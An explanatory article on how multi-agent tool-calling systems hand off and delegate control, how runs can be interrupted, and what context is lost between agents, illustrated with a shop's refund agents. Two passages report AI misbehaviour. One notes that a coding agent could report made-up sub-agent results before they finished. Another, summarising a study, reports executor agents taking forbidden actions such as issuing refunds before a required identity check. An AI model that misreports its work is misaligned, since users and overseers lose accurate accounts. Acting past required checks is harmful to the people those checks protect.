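# Control-flow handoff and interruption in multi-agent tool-calling systems

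## What control flow means when a model picks the next step

Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps, including which branch it takes, how often a loop repeats, and when it stops. In conventional software, a programmer fixes that order in advance. Many AI systems now leave part of it to a language model, which reads a request, picks a tool such as a database search or a payment function, reads the result, and picks again. Some systems split the work among several models with different instructions, and a model may also choose which of them acts next.

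This makes such systems flexible but also harder to stop. A person who wants to halt or redirect one needs to know when the instruction will take effect and what the system will already have done by then. Both depend on fairly mundane mechanisms.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions and tools it can call. A tool call is a structured request, such as "look up order" with an order number. The model only writes the request, and an ordinary program around it, called the runtime, executes the call and returns the result.

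### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the toolkit behind its coding agent Claude Code, divides the loop into five steps. The runtime first sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, tool descriptions and any earlier conversation. The model responds with text, tool calls, or both. The runtime executes any calls and sends the results back to the model. The second and third steps repeat until the model responds without any tool calls, and the runtime then returns that text as the final answer.

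Anthropic's example is a request to fix failing tests. In its first response, the model calls a tool to run the test suite, which shows three failures. In its second, it reads two files. In its third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth response is a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that response contains no tool call.

From here on, a turn means one model response, which may contain several tool calls, so each of those four responses is a turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, instead uses "turn" for the whole exchange from the user's message to the final answer, which could include hundreds of tool calls. A system that "stops at the end of the turn" could therefore stop after one response or only after the whole exchange, depending on the definition.

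By default, a normal run ends when the model stops calling tools. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers cap the number of tool-using turns and the money spent, but neither has a default limit.

### What the model can see

The context is everything the model receives on a given turn. Bolin explains that in Codex, the runtime resends the entire conversation with each request and appends the latest tool call and its result, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The system prompt consists of standing instructions near the start of the context, where a developer states what the agent is for and what it must not do.

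The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (short fragments of text). Instructions, tool descriptions, messages, results and the model's own output all take up room in it. When the window is nearly full, most long-running agents use compaction, in which the runtime replaces earlier context with a summary and continues. There is no settled method for this. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identifies seven different compaction strategies.

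Compaction can change what an agent does next. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be missing from the summary, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the runtime inserts into every request. Suppose a supervisor tells an agent early in a long session to ask before refunding more than $50. A summary could omit that instruction. A developer could instead enforce the limit with a hook, a function that the runtime runs before or after a tool call. Because hooks are outside the context, the hook would still reject refunds over $50 after compaction removed the instruction.

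### Who chooses the next step

Control flow can be arranged in three broad ways. Ordinary code can fix the sequence and call the model only for particular jobs, such as classifying a complaint or drafting a reply. The model can instead choose every step. In the third arrangement, the model chooses only among steps that code currently permits. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the first arrangement a workflow and reserves "agent" for the second. Among Rombaut's 13 coding agents, the model chose the next step in nine, surrounding code set the sequence in two, and one left navigation to the user. The last, Prometheus, was a hybrid in which the model picked tools within each stage and code controlled movement between stages.

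*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for fixed code on the grounds that a model's output is a sample from a probability distribution, so a model that decides the next step is sampling the control flow too. Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A three-line loop visits every page exactly once, whereas a model in charge of the same loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or finish early. Small error rates also compound. If each choice is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of fifty choices is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

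That arithmetic assumes mistakes are never corrected, but an agent that skips a page can sometimes notice and go back. Qi and colleagues report that their code-driven agent completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, within 15 steps. The best competing agent they list completed 80.4% with a limit of 100 steps. But the competing agents came from a public leaderboard and differed in much more than whether code or a model controlled the loop.

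Lwin and Kumar (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had three models translate old COBOL programs into Python with the same prompts, tools and inputs, varying only whether code or the model controlled the sequence. Average accuracy on the test cases differed by no more than half a percentage point. Fixed code did slightly better in the worst runs, and model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 with fixed code and more than $140 with model control. But model control produced a program that passed every test more often, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Being able to try something else after a failure seems to help even in a job with well-defined stages. This job also had ready-made tests, and Lwin and Kumar caution that fixed pipelines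 may offer less where good checks are missing.

Nobody can write down the sequence of steps for open-ended work beforehand. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives this as the reason for letting a model direct research, since each finding changes what is worth looking up next. But two runs from identical prompts can then take different paths, which makes failures hard to reproduce. Qi and colleagues also concede that model control suits exploratory tasks.

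The third arrangement is meant to keep some of both, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 703 simulated customer-support conversations. The single-prompt version of the agent had the whole procedure and all the tools in one prompt. In the staged version, code evaluated each tool result, selected the next stage and gave the model only that stage's instructions and tools. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the staged version scored 0.717 and the single-prompt version 0.564. Nearly all of that gap came from conversations in which something went wrong. When every tool worked and the customer supplied every detail, the two scored about the same (0.873 and 0.871). When a tool failed, the staged version scored 0.857 and the single-prompt version 0.511, often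 because the single-prompt agent continued despite the failure.

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a complete flowchart in its system prompt to the same model receiving one step at a time from LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents as graphs. The step-by-step version failed in 24% of travel bookings, 9% of technical-support conversations and 17% of insurance claims, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the full-flowchart version, which cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. The title claims more than this result shows. A separate model call chose the branch at every fork in the LangGraph version, so the design still sampled its control decisions while showing the model less of the procedure. Balaji and colleagues had code make that choice. The two studies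 also used different measures, as one checked the sequence of tool calls and the other used a language model to grade the conversations.

More recent results support tracking progress outside the agent. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran customer-service tasks four times each with GPT 5.4 and counted a task as passed only if all four runs succeeded. A separate verifier, also a language model, compared the conversation with a graph of the company's policy and reported the missing step to the agent, while code stored the position reached in the graph. This raised the average score across three domains from 0.42 to 0.62. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.250 alone, 0.325 with the graph in its own prompt, and 0.675 with the external tracker. On retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt lowered the score.

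Even so, PolicyGuide is mostly advisory. The runtime blocks the first unauthorised call that would change an account, then lets later ones through until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call will succeed. A runtime that refuses every refund call until the policy check has returned guarantees that the check comes first, whereas a reminder only makes this likely. But somebody must then define the permitted paths in advance, and the agent can't resolve a customer's problem if it fits none of them.

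### One refund, traced

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* illustrates its guidance with a triage agent that can pass a customer to a billing or refund specialist. The running example here is a slightly fuller version. A shop has a triage agent, which receives every message, and a refund agent. The triage agent has one tool, look up order. The refund agent has four: check refund policy, fetch shipping record, issue refund and send email. A customer writes that order 1182, a $60 kettle, never arrived.

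| Turn | Agent | What the model requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage | Look up order 1182 | The database returns a paid order, sent 12 days ago |
| 2 | Triage | Transfer to the refund agent | The refund agent takes over the conversation |
| 3 | Refund | Check refund policy; fetch shipping record | The policy allows refunds for lost parcels; the carrier lists this one as lost |
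| 4 | Refund | Issue refund of $60; send email | The payment service confirms; the mail server sends the message |
| 5 | Refund | No tool call, only text | The customer reads that the money is on its way, and the loop ends |

The first three tools only read. The other two have side effects, which are changes a tool makes outside the model. One moves money, and the other sends an email. Each side effect has a commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw it. The email's commit point is when the mail server sends it.

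*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment in much the same way, as the point when an effect becomes durable or externally visible and the runtime can no longer roll it back automatically. It separates changes to local files, which a runtime can make in a shadow copy and discard, from messages and payments, which the runtime can only hold back until it is ready to release them. An effect can pass this commit point while the tool can still undo it. For example, if the payment service lets the shop void a refund within the hour, the tool can withdraw the refund even after the runtime can no longer roll it back automatically. A correction after the commit point, such as charging the customer again, is a new action with its own side effects.

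Control can change hands, or a person can step in, at several points in this trace. Between turns, when no tool is running, the runtime can add a message from the customer, change the instructions or end the run. If it ends the run after turn 3, the shop loses only some computing time.

Stopping a run between calls is riskier because it can leave the task half done. In turn 4, the model requested a refund and an email together, so it wrote the email before it knew whether the refund had gone through. If someone halts the run after the refund, the customer has the money but no explanation. If the runtime had sent the email first, the same halt would leave the customer with a promised refund that hadn't been paid. Between calls, a hook can also reject a call, or an approval gate can hold it until a person agrees.

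During a call, the runtime has sent its request and is waiting for a reply. Suppose it requests the refund at noon, the payment service commits it one second later, and the confirmation arrives one second after that. If a cancellation arrives in that last second, the call still looks unfinished even though the payment has already gone out. Timeouts are ambiguous in the same way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of agents that accidentally repeat side effects, gives as its first reliability rule for agents that a timeout or dropped connection does not prove the action failed. An agent that simply tries again may issue the refund twice and send the customer $120.

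The remaining place is the transfer after turn 2, when the refund agent's instructions replace the triage agent's in governing what happens next. If the customer writes "wait, the neighbour has it" just as the runtime makes the switch, the message has to reach the refund agent before turn 4, because the triage agent no longer controls the next step and has no tool to recall the money.

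## Delegating a task and handing over a conversation

In the refund trace, the triage agent handed over the conversation after turn 2 and never got it back. The shop could instead have built the triage agent to ask the refund agent to deal with order 1182, wait for the outcome, and then write to the customer itself.

In delegation, the caller gives a sub-agent a description of a task, the sub-agent returns a result, and the caller continues. In a handoff, another agent becomes the active one and decides what happens next, including whether to answer the user directly. OpenAI advises developers to choose between the two by first deciding which agent should be responsible for the final answer the user sees.

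A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it delegates a task or hands over the conversation. In Docker Agent, Docker's software for running teams of agents, `transfer_task` delegates a task, while `transfer_to_refund_agent` in OpenAI's toolkit hands over the conversation. A more reliable test is whether the sender automatically gets another turn when the receiver finishes.

### A handoff, step by step

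OpenAI's Agents SDK, which replaced an earlier OpenAI research project called Swarm, treats a handoff as a kind of tool call. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, singled this out as an interesting idea.

Suppose the shop's developer lists the refund agent among the triage agent's permitted handoffs. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the runtime turns that entry into a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`, which the triage agent's model receives alongside "look up order". The tool's default description, shown in the source code in OpenAI's *Handoffs* reference for Python, is one sentence about handing the request to that agent, plus whatever the developer has written about the agent. The model uses that description and its own instructions to decide whether to transfer a customer. A developer can also attach a condition to the handoff, and the runtime hides the tool from the model whenever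 the condition is false.

In turn 2, the model calls the tool. The runtime first runs the developer's callback, if there is one, which might log the transfer or start fetching data the refund agent will need. It then makes the refund agent active and adds a short tool result to the conversation with the new agent's name.

In OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run keeps looping after a handoff, just as it does after an ordinary tool call, but the next request uses the refund agent's instructions and tools instead of the triage agent's. The triage agent has no result to wait for because the refund agent doesn't run inside the transfer call.

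By default, the refund agent reads the entire conversation so far, including the customer's complaint, the order lookup and its result, and the transfer. That is how it could check the shipping record in turn 3 without asking the customer for the order number again.

Some guardrails, the checks that a developer attaches to an agent's input or output, don't run when one agent hands a conversation to another. According to a copy of the Python guide, also titled *Handoffs*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop attached a fraud check to the refund agent's input, it would not run when the triage agent handed over a customer. The guide recommends putting checks around individual tool calls instead. A fraud check on the refund tool would run with or without a handoff.

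### What the sender can attach, remove or repackage

OpenAI's toolkit offers three ways to adjust what crosses over in a handoff, and developers can easily expect too much of each.

The first is structured input, a small set of fields that the model fills in when it calls the transfer tool. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent sends a customer to the refund agent with the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high". The runtime parses these values and passes them to the callback, which can log or store them before the refund agent starts.

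The refund agent's main input is still the conversation, and the fields don't affect which agent receives it. If the model sets the priority to "high", the customer still goes to the same refund agent as everyone else. A shop with a separate agent for urgent refunds would have to register a second handoff and let the model choose between them, or write a custom handoff whose code picks the agent when it is called. A schema can check that the priority is one of the permitted values, but not that the case is urgent.

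An input filter is a function that edits the history before the receiver reads it. The filter gets the history in three parts: what existed before the run began, what the run produced before the current turn, and what the current turn produced, including the transfer. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. In the refund example, that would delete the order lookup, so the refund agent would have no record that the order was paid and left the warehouse 12 days ago, and no tool to repeat the lookup.

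A filter changes only the next model's input. It doesn't alter the receiver's instructions or permissions, and it can't remove text that the runtime has already streamed to the customer. A developer can set one filter for all handoffs and another for a specific handoff, but the specific filter replaces the general one for that handoff. If a shop has a general filter that strips card numbers and a developer later gives the refund handoff its own filter to shorten the history, the card numbers will go through unless the new filter strips them too.

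The last option, nested history, folds the earlier transcript into one message and puts markers around it. If a run has several handoffs, the runtime keeps adding to that block. OpenAI calls the result a summary, but by default an ordinary function assembles it without another model call. A developer can substitute a different function.

Nested history changes how the earlier conversation is presented to the receiving agent, but not which agent acts next or what instructions it follows. The folded message is an assistant message, so the customer's complaint appears as a quotation within the assistant's text instead of as a user message. OpenAI turned nested history on by default in version 0.6.0 of the Python toolkit and off by default in 0.7.0. An application that relied on the defaults could therefore have shown its receiving agents a differently arranged conversation after each upgrade,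 with no change to its own code. The feature is still an optional beta in the Python guide, and it does not affect handoffs that already have an explicit filter.

### How three frameworks arrange it

Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems* describes delegation as a hierarchy, in which work goes from parent to child and back, and handoffs as a graph of peers. A delegated task runs in its own session, and the parent supplies the child's name, a description of the task and the expected output. A handoff stays in the same session. Its tool takes only the next agent's name, so the call cannot include a reason or a priority.

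LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models, offers a handoff design called AgentWorkflow and a delegation design with an orchestrator. It illustrates both with a team of agents that researches, writes and reviews a report.

| Transfer | Who may receive control | What the receiver gets | Does the sender wait? | How control comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, handoff | Agents registered as handoffs, one tool for each | The whole conversation, unless filtered or nested | No | Only through another handoff |
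| OpenAI, agent as tool | Agents that the developer has wrapped as tools | The input in the tool call | Yes | The result returns to the manager |
| Docker, delegation | Agents on the parent's list of sub-agents | A task description and the expected output | Yes | The result returns to the parent |
| Docker, handoff | Agents on the sender's list of handoffs | The whole conversation | No | Only through another handoff |
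| LlamaIndex, AgentWorkflow | Agents on the sender's list of permitted receivers | State shared by the team, such as notes and the current draft | No | Another handoff, or the active agent returns control to the user |
| LlamaIndex, orchestrator | Agents that the developer has wrapped as tools | A prompt from the orchestrator, or text that code builds from shared state | Yes | The tool always returns to the orchestrator |

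In every row, a developer writes the list of possible receivers and the model chooses from it. The triage agent can send a customer to the wrong specialist, but not to an agent that isn't on its list. Each handoff also works in only one direction. In OpenAI's example, the triage agent can hand off to the refund agent, but the refund agent has no handoffs, so a customer sent there by mistake can't go back.

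The last row of the table shows that delegation need not depend on a model writing a good task description. In LlamaIndex's example, the orchestrator calls the writing agent without telling it anything. The tool's code builds the prompt from the research notes and any feedback in the shared state. If there are no notes yet, the tool returns a message saying so without starting the writer. The orchestrator still decides when to call the writing agent, but it can't leave out the notes.

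Docker Agent normally asks the user to confirm tool calls, but it always approves `transfer_task` automatically, so the user sees no prompt when one agent delegates a task to another. Neither of Docker's two transfer tools works across a network. For remote agents, Docker's *Handoff Tool* points to a separate set of tools that use A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

### The refund, both ways

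In a handoff, the triage agent sees the customer's message and the order record, makes the transfer, and sees nothing after that. The refund agent sees the message, the order record, and the transfer, along with the refund policy, the carrier's record, and the results of its own two actions. When the refund agent writes that the money is on its way, the runtime delivers that text to the customer.

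With delegation, the triage agent looks up the order as before. In turn 2, it calls the refund agent as a tool, with a task such as "Order 1182, a $60 kettle, paid and sent 12 days ago. The customer says it never arrived. Refund it if the policy allows, and report what you did." The refund agent starts its own loop and sees only its instructions and this task. It checks the policy and the shipping record, issues the refund, sends the email, and finishes with a report such as "I refunded $60 and emailed a confirmation. The carrier lists the parcel as lost." The runtime returns this report as a tool result to the triage agent, which writes the reply in turn 3.

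The triage agent has now told the customer about a refund without having the policy or the carrier's record in its context. If the customer asks when the parcel went missing, the triage agent must delegate again or reply that it doesn't have the date. The refund agent never received the original complaint. If the customer had mentioned that a neighbour sometimes takes in parcels, the refund agent would have that detail only if the triage agent had passed it on.

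With delegation, the triage agent writes the final reply, but the refund agent can still contact the customer. It has the email tool, and its message may arrive before the triage agent has written anything. A shop that wants all messages to come from one agent would have to move that tool to the triage agent.

If the customer then writes "wait, the neighbour has it", a handoff at least allows the message to go to the agent that is about to issue the refund. With delegation, the triage agent can't react because it gets no turn until the result comes back, so the runtime would need some way to pass the message to the agent doing the task.

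The two designs can also differ in which agent receives the user's next message. In Docker Agent, the specialist that receives a handoff handles the rest of the session. In OpenAI's toolkit, a handoff lasts only for the current run. The run's result identifies the last active agent, but the shop's code has to decide whether to send the customer's next message to that agent or back to triage. If the refund agent ends a run by asking "Shall I refund your original card?" and the code restarts at triage, the customer's "yes" goes to an agent that can't issue refunds.

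### Letting code make the transfer

Docker's stated reason for forced handoffs is that a model may fail to call a transfer tool. In a forced handoff, the runtime passes the conversation to a named agent whenever the current one produces a final response. In Docker's example, one agent extracts facts and the next summarises them. The summariser always runs, even if the first model would otherwise have ended the job there, and it still sees the full conversation.

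A forced handoff always goes to the same agent. When the destination depends on the request, Docker Agent can run a hook before an agent starts or after it finishes to choose the next agent. An ordinary command can make the choice, so a shop could send every order over $500 to a senior refund agent without calling a model. The runtime checks the choice against a list of permitted agents. With this routing, every new user request starts again at the entry agent, although earlier parts of the conversation remain visible.

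In LlamaIndex's third design, a model writes an ordered list of steps, each naming an agent and a message for it. Code runs the steps in order, gives the model the updated state, and prompts it to decide whether more work is necessary. This fixes the order within each plan, but the model still chooses the plan and when to stop. LlamaIndex recommends this design only when the other two can't express the sequence a developer needs.

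### Sub-agents that run in the background

Ordinary delegation is sequential, so a coordinator with three independent questions has to wait for the first answer before it can delegate the second question. Docker Agent therefore has separate tools for background work. Starting a background agent immediately returns a task number, which the coordinator can use later to check on the task, wait for it, read its result or stop it.

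Claude Code has gone further and made background work the default. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a sub-agent that runs alongside the main conversation and delivers its report as a notification in a later turn. In an interactive session, the main agent can't choose to wait for a sub-agent unless the user first changes a setting.

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts with its own instructions, a task message from the main agent, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's status. It doesn't see the main agent's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. Two built-in sub-agents, for exploring code and for planning, also skip most of the instruction files, so a rule such as "ignore this folder" reaches them only if the task message repeats it.

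A fork is a sub-agent that inherits the parent's whole conversation, instructions and tools but returns only its final result. It partly matches both sides of Docker's comparison, since it gets as much context as the receiver of a handoff but returns a result, as in delegation. How much context to pass and which agent keeps control are separate choices, though most frameworks combine them.

Background work can also outlast the agent that requested it, which raises the question of who gets the report. In an interactive Claude Code session, a sub-agent that starts its own background sub-agents waits for their results before finishing. When a program controls Claude Code with forking switched off, the sub-agent doesn't wait. A late report then goes to the main conversation, whose agent didn't write the task and may never have seen it.

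### Limits on nesting

A system that lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents needs some way to limit the tree's growth. Anthropic announced nested sub-agents for Claude Code, with a cap of five levels, in *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). According to the product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company turned nesting off by default on July 21 and restored it three days later with a limit of three levels. The default was still three levels below the main conversation in November 2026, and users can change it.

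A sub-agent at the limit, in the third layer, doesn't get the tool for starting other sub-agents, so it has to do the work itself and return one summary. A fork at the limit keeps the tool in its list, but calling it returns an error. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, also withholds such tools at its limit, which is five layers by default.

Limiting depth alone still allows a large number of agents. If every agent started five sub-agents, there would be 155 sub-agents across three layers and 3,905 across five. Both products therefore limit breadth as well. OpenClaw allows each agent five active children by default, which permits this same growth, so it also needs separate limits on how many run at once. Claude Code refuses to start another sub-agent while 20 are running, and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Resuming a finished sub-agent skips that check, so the number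 running can go somewhat above 20.

Neither kind of limit stops an agent from starting sub-agents one after another indefinitely. On July 17, Anthropic added a cap of 200 sub-agents per Claude Code session to stop runaway delegation loops. It removed the cap on August 7 so that long sessions could continue to add agents. Having no limit on the total seems reasonable when somebody is watching the terminal, but riskier for unattended jobs.

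### Loops and unanswered requests

A handoff loop can arise from the agents' instructions alone, without a runtime fault or a bad decision by a model. Suppose the shop tells the triage agent to send every customer with a lost parcel to the refund agent, and tells the refund agent to send back anyone who doesn't want a refund. A customer whose kettle is lost asks for a replacement. The triage agent transfers her because the parcel is lost, and the refund agent returns her because she doesn't want a refund. Each round adds only two more transfers to the conversation.

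Repeated transfers in the history may lead a model to try something else, but a filter that removes tool calls also removes the record of those transfers. A cap on the number of turns would end the loop but leave the customer without an answer. It may be better to attach a condition to the transfer back to triage, so that the runtime hides that transfer after its first use. The refund agent would then have to reply, if only to explain that it can't arrange a replacement and that she should call the shop.

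Banning all cycles would rule out useful ones. In LlamaIndex's report team, the reviewer can send a draft back to the writer, who can then send it to the reviewer again. Docker permits cycles when models choose the handoffs, but it rejects cycles of forced handoffs when it loads the configuration, because each final response would trigger the next transfer and no agent could end the run.

Delegation can also loop when a sub-agent passes its entire task to another sub-agent, which may do the same. Anthropic reported on July 7 that it had made Claude Code's sub-agents less likely to pass on their entire task. The nesting limit also helps, and it ends the loop more gracefully than a cap on turns because the last agent in the chain can't delegate and has to attempt the work.

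Requests can also go unanswered because the runtime treats any response without a tool call as the final answer, even if it is only a promise to act. If the triage agent writes "I'm passing you to our refund team now" but doesn't call the transfer tool, the run ends and the customer is left waiting for a team that never received the request. OpenAI recommends including a standard passage about handoffs in each agent's instructions because models then respond more reliably, but only a transfer triggered by code, rather than by the model, rules out this failure.

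When a task is delegated, the sub-agent's questions may not reach the user. If the refund agent ends its work by asking which card to credit, the question goes to the triage agent as a tool result, and the customer sees it only if the triage agent passes it on. Running sub-agents in the background adds the risk that the main agent reports made-up results before they finish. Claude Code could do this until Anthropic changed the behaviour in July 2026.

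A single message can also contain two requests, such as a refund for the kettle and a new delivery address for a different order. A handoff moves the whole conversation, so the refund agent receives both requests but has the tools only for the refund. It issues and confirms the refund, and the run ends with the second parcel still on its way to the old address. If the triage agent had delegated the refund instead, it would have got the conversation back and could then have dealt with the address change.

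## What is lost when one agent takes over from another

A transfer can reach the right agent and still leave it with less information than the sender had. Suppose the shop forbids refunds until it has confirmed the customer's identity. Someone asks for a refund on order 1182 from an email address that isn't on the account, and the triage agent works out that the identity check must come first. It then delegates the job to the refund agent with the note "Parcel lost, refund $60. ID check still outstanding." The note mentions the check but omits the rule that it must come before the refund, so the refund agent could easily pay now and leave the check for later.

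Other losses waste time and money without breaking a rule. An agent that takes over partway through a task may repeat work because nobody recorded it, or build on a mistake because the record presents it as settled. Most measurements so far come from invented office tasks and software repairs.

### How a requirement becomes a suggestion

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines operational state preservation as keeping an earlier judgment's power to limit what the next agent does. A handoff can mention an issue without preserving that power. In the paper's example, a reviewer finds that nobody has approved the sharing of a document. The handoff describes the missing approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent acknowledges the gap but tries to send the document anyway.

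The experiment had three stages. A reviewer model read the whole file, including the policy, and identified the unmet condition that blocked the action. A separate model call wrote the handoff. An executor model then chose from a fixed list of actions. It had access to the handoff and the goal, but not to the full policy or the approval status. The tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log.

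The reviewer found the blocking condition in all 1,296 main episodes, so a missed condition can't explain the later failures. Matched versions of a task had the same permissions and differed only in the handoff. In the control, which Sun and colleagues call direct state, the handoff passed on the blocking condition unchanged.

They tested five ways a handoff might weaken the condition. The table gives one version of each, as it might be worded in the refund case.

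| Change to the handoff | How it might read in the refund case | Condition weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct state (control) | "Do not refund until identity is confirmed" | 0% | 0% |
| Compression through several summaries | "Lost parcel, $60, ID outstanding" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral, which leaves the check to a later agent | "Refund agent to look at ID if needed" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
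| Convergence, which repeats that the risk is low | "All agreed this is a routine refund" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation, which fits the condition into work already under way | "Refund goes out today, ID check to follow" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution, which cites a similar earlier case | "Refunded without a check in March" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Sun and colleagues also tried adding a deadline, a note of consensus and a summary of who was responsible. Each of these weakened the condition in about 35% of handoffs and led to a forbidden action in 25% to 31%.

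The two columns of results measure different things. Sun and colleagues counted a condition as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat or a later check, or if it omitted details such as the permitted alternative. Some handoffs in the 97.2% were therefore still good enough to stop the executor. Ownership deferral weakened fewer handoffs than compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because a bare summary only leaves the executor short of information, whereas a deferred check appears to give it the authority to decide.

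These rates are a poor guide to how often deployed systems fail, because most of the handoffs came from conditions designed to put pressure on the requirement. The executor was also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so once the requirement had become a caveat, an executor that chose a forbidden action was partly following instructions. Results also differed by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on did so in 58.3% of episodes.

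Ordinary summarising can still weaken a condition and lead to forbidden actions. In a smaller comparison, with 48 episodes per version, a light summary weakened the condition in 25% of handoffs and led to no forbidden actions. A normal handoff, which simulated two summaries in a row, weakened the condition every time, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes. The versions also differed in format, so the extra summary may not account for the whole increase.

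A system that checks only the final action would have given the light summary a perfect score, but the weak note would still be in the record, where another agent might read it later.

### Rediscovering work that somebody has already done

A coding agent that takes over a half-finished repair can see the edited files, but not why the previous agent edited them or which tests it had already run. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort needed to recover this information.

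They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether a repair works. An agent running the model Qwen started each task. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first change to the source code, its first test result after that change, and its first change following a failed test. Not every run reached the last point, so this produced 181 half-finished repairs. A second agent took over each one with the original task and the edited files, plus one of four kinds of history:

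- nothing further;
- the full trace of what the first agent had done;
- a free-form summary;
- a structured note with fixed fields.

Some of the structured note, including the changed files and the latest test command and its result, came directly from the logs. A model filled in the rest, such as what the first agent had understood, what remained uncertain and what to do next.

When one Qwen agent took over from another with only the files, the median run took 99 recorded steps, counting both model actions and tool results. The median fell to 41 with the full trace, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured note. Two other successor models, Gemma and Devstral, also needed fewer steps when given any of these forms of history.

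With the full trace, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. The trace still halved the total text Qwen processed, from 1.63 million tokens to 811,000, because the second agent had less to investigate. The figures for the notes don't include the work of writing them.

Success rates improved less. Qwen solved 46.4% of the tasks with just the files and 50.8% to 52.5% with some history. Only its gain from the full trace was statistically significant. Devstral improved more, from 34.3% to between 43.6% and 49.2%.

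Much of Devstral's improvement with a summary came from leaving finished repairs alone. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the problem when KC and Budathoki interrupted it. Devstral kept 77.0% of these repairs working when it had only the files, and 98.4% when it had a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary. For agents like Devstral, the most useful information in a handoff may be that the task is already done.

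Notes can also omit information the next agent needs. In one repair, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and Qwen failed, although it succeeded with the full trace or a free-form summary. In another, only the structured note led to a working repair, because it identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's fix. KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the history as evidence and to check important claims against the files.

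### Passing a run to a stronger or weaker model

Developers often change models partway through a task. They may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it struggles, or use the stronger model for the hard reasoning and let the cheap one finish. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) calls these escalation and downshift, and tests both on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol.

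Ganz and colleagues set seven switch points between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps the starting model normally took on tasks of similar difficulty. At the 25th percentile, for example, a quarter of the starting model's runs on similar tasks would already have ended. A fixed switch after, say, 20 steps would come early in some tasks and after the end of others. The researchers compared only tasks on which a switch had happened.

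The incoming model always received the edited files. It received the history in full, as a summary written by the outgoing model, as a summary it wrote itself, or not at all. Ganz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the developer paid for the weak model's unfinished work, discarded its history and edits, and restarted with the strong model.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The single-model results differ because different tasks reached the switch in each direction.

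| Arrangement | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model throughout | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Strong model throughout | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with outgoing model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
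| Switch with incoming model's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Switch with edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Abandon and restart with strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | Not tested | Not tested |

With the Claude models, escalating from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start and solved fewer tasks. Restarting with Opus would have solved more tasks for less money, even counting the cost of Haiku's discarded work. Most of the extra cost came from the higher price of each step, because Opus had to process Haiku's long history as well as its own work.

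Full history was cheaper for the GPT pair, but it recovered only about a third of the strong model's advantage. Sol solved 67.5% of the tasks with the history and 79.7% without it, and the average run increased from 17 steps to 25 when the history was removed. Sol may have accepted some of Luna's wrong conclusions when it could read them and investigated for itself when it couldn't, though the step counts alone don't establish this. Restarting produced even better results and cost about one cent more per task.

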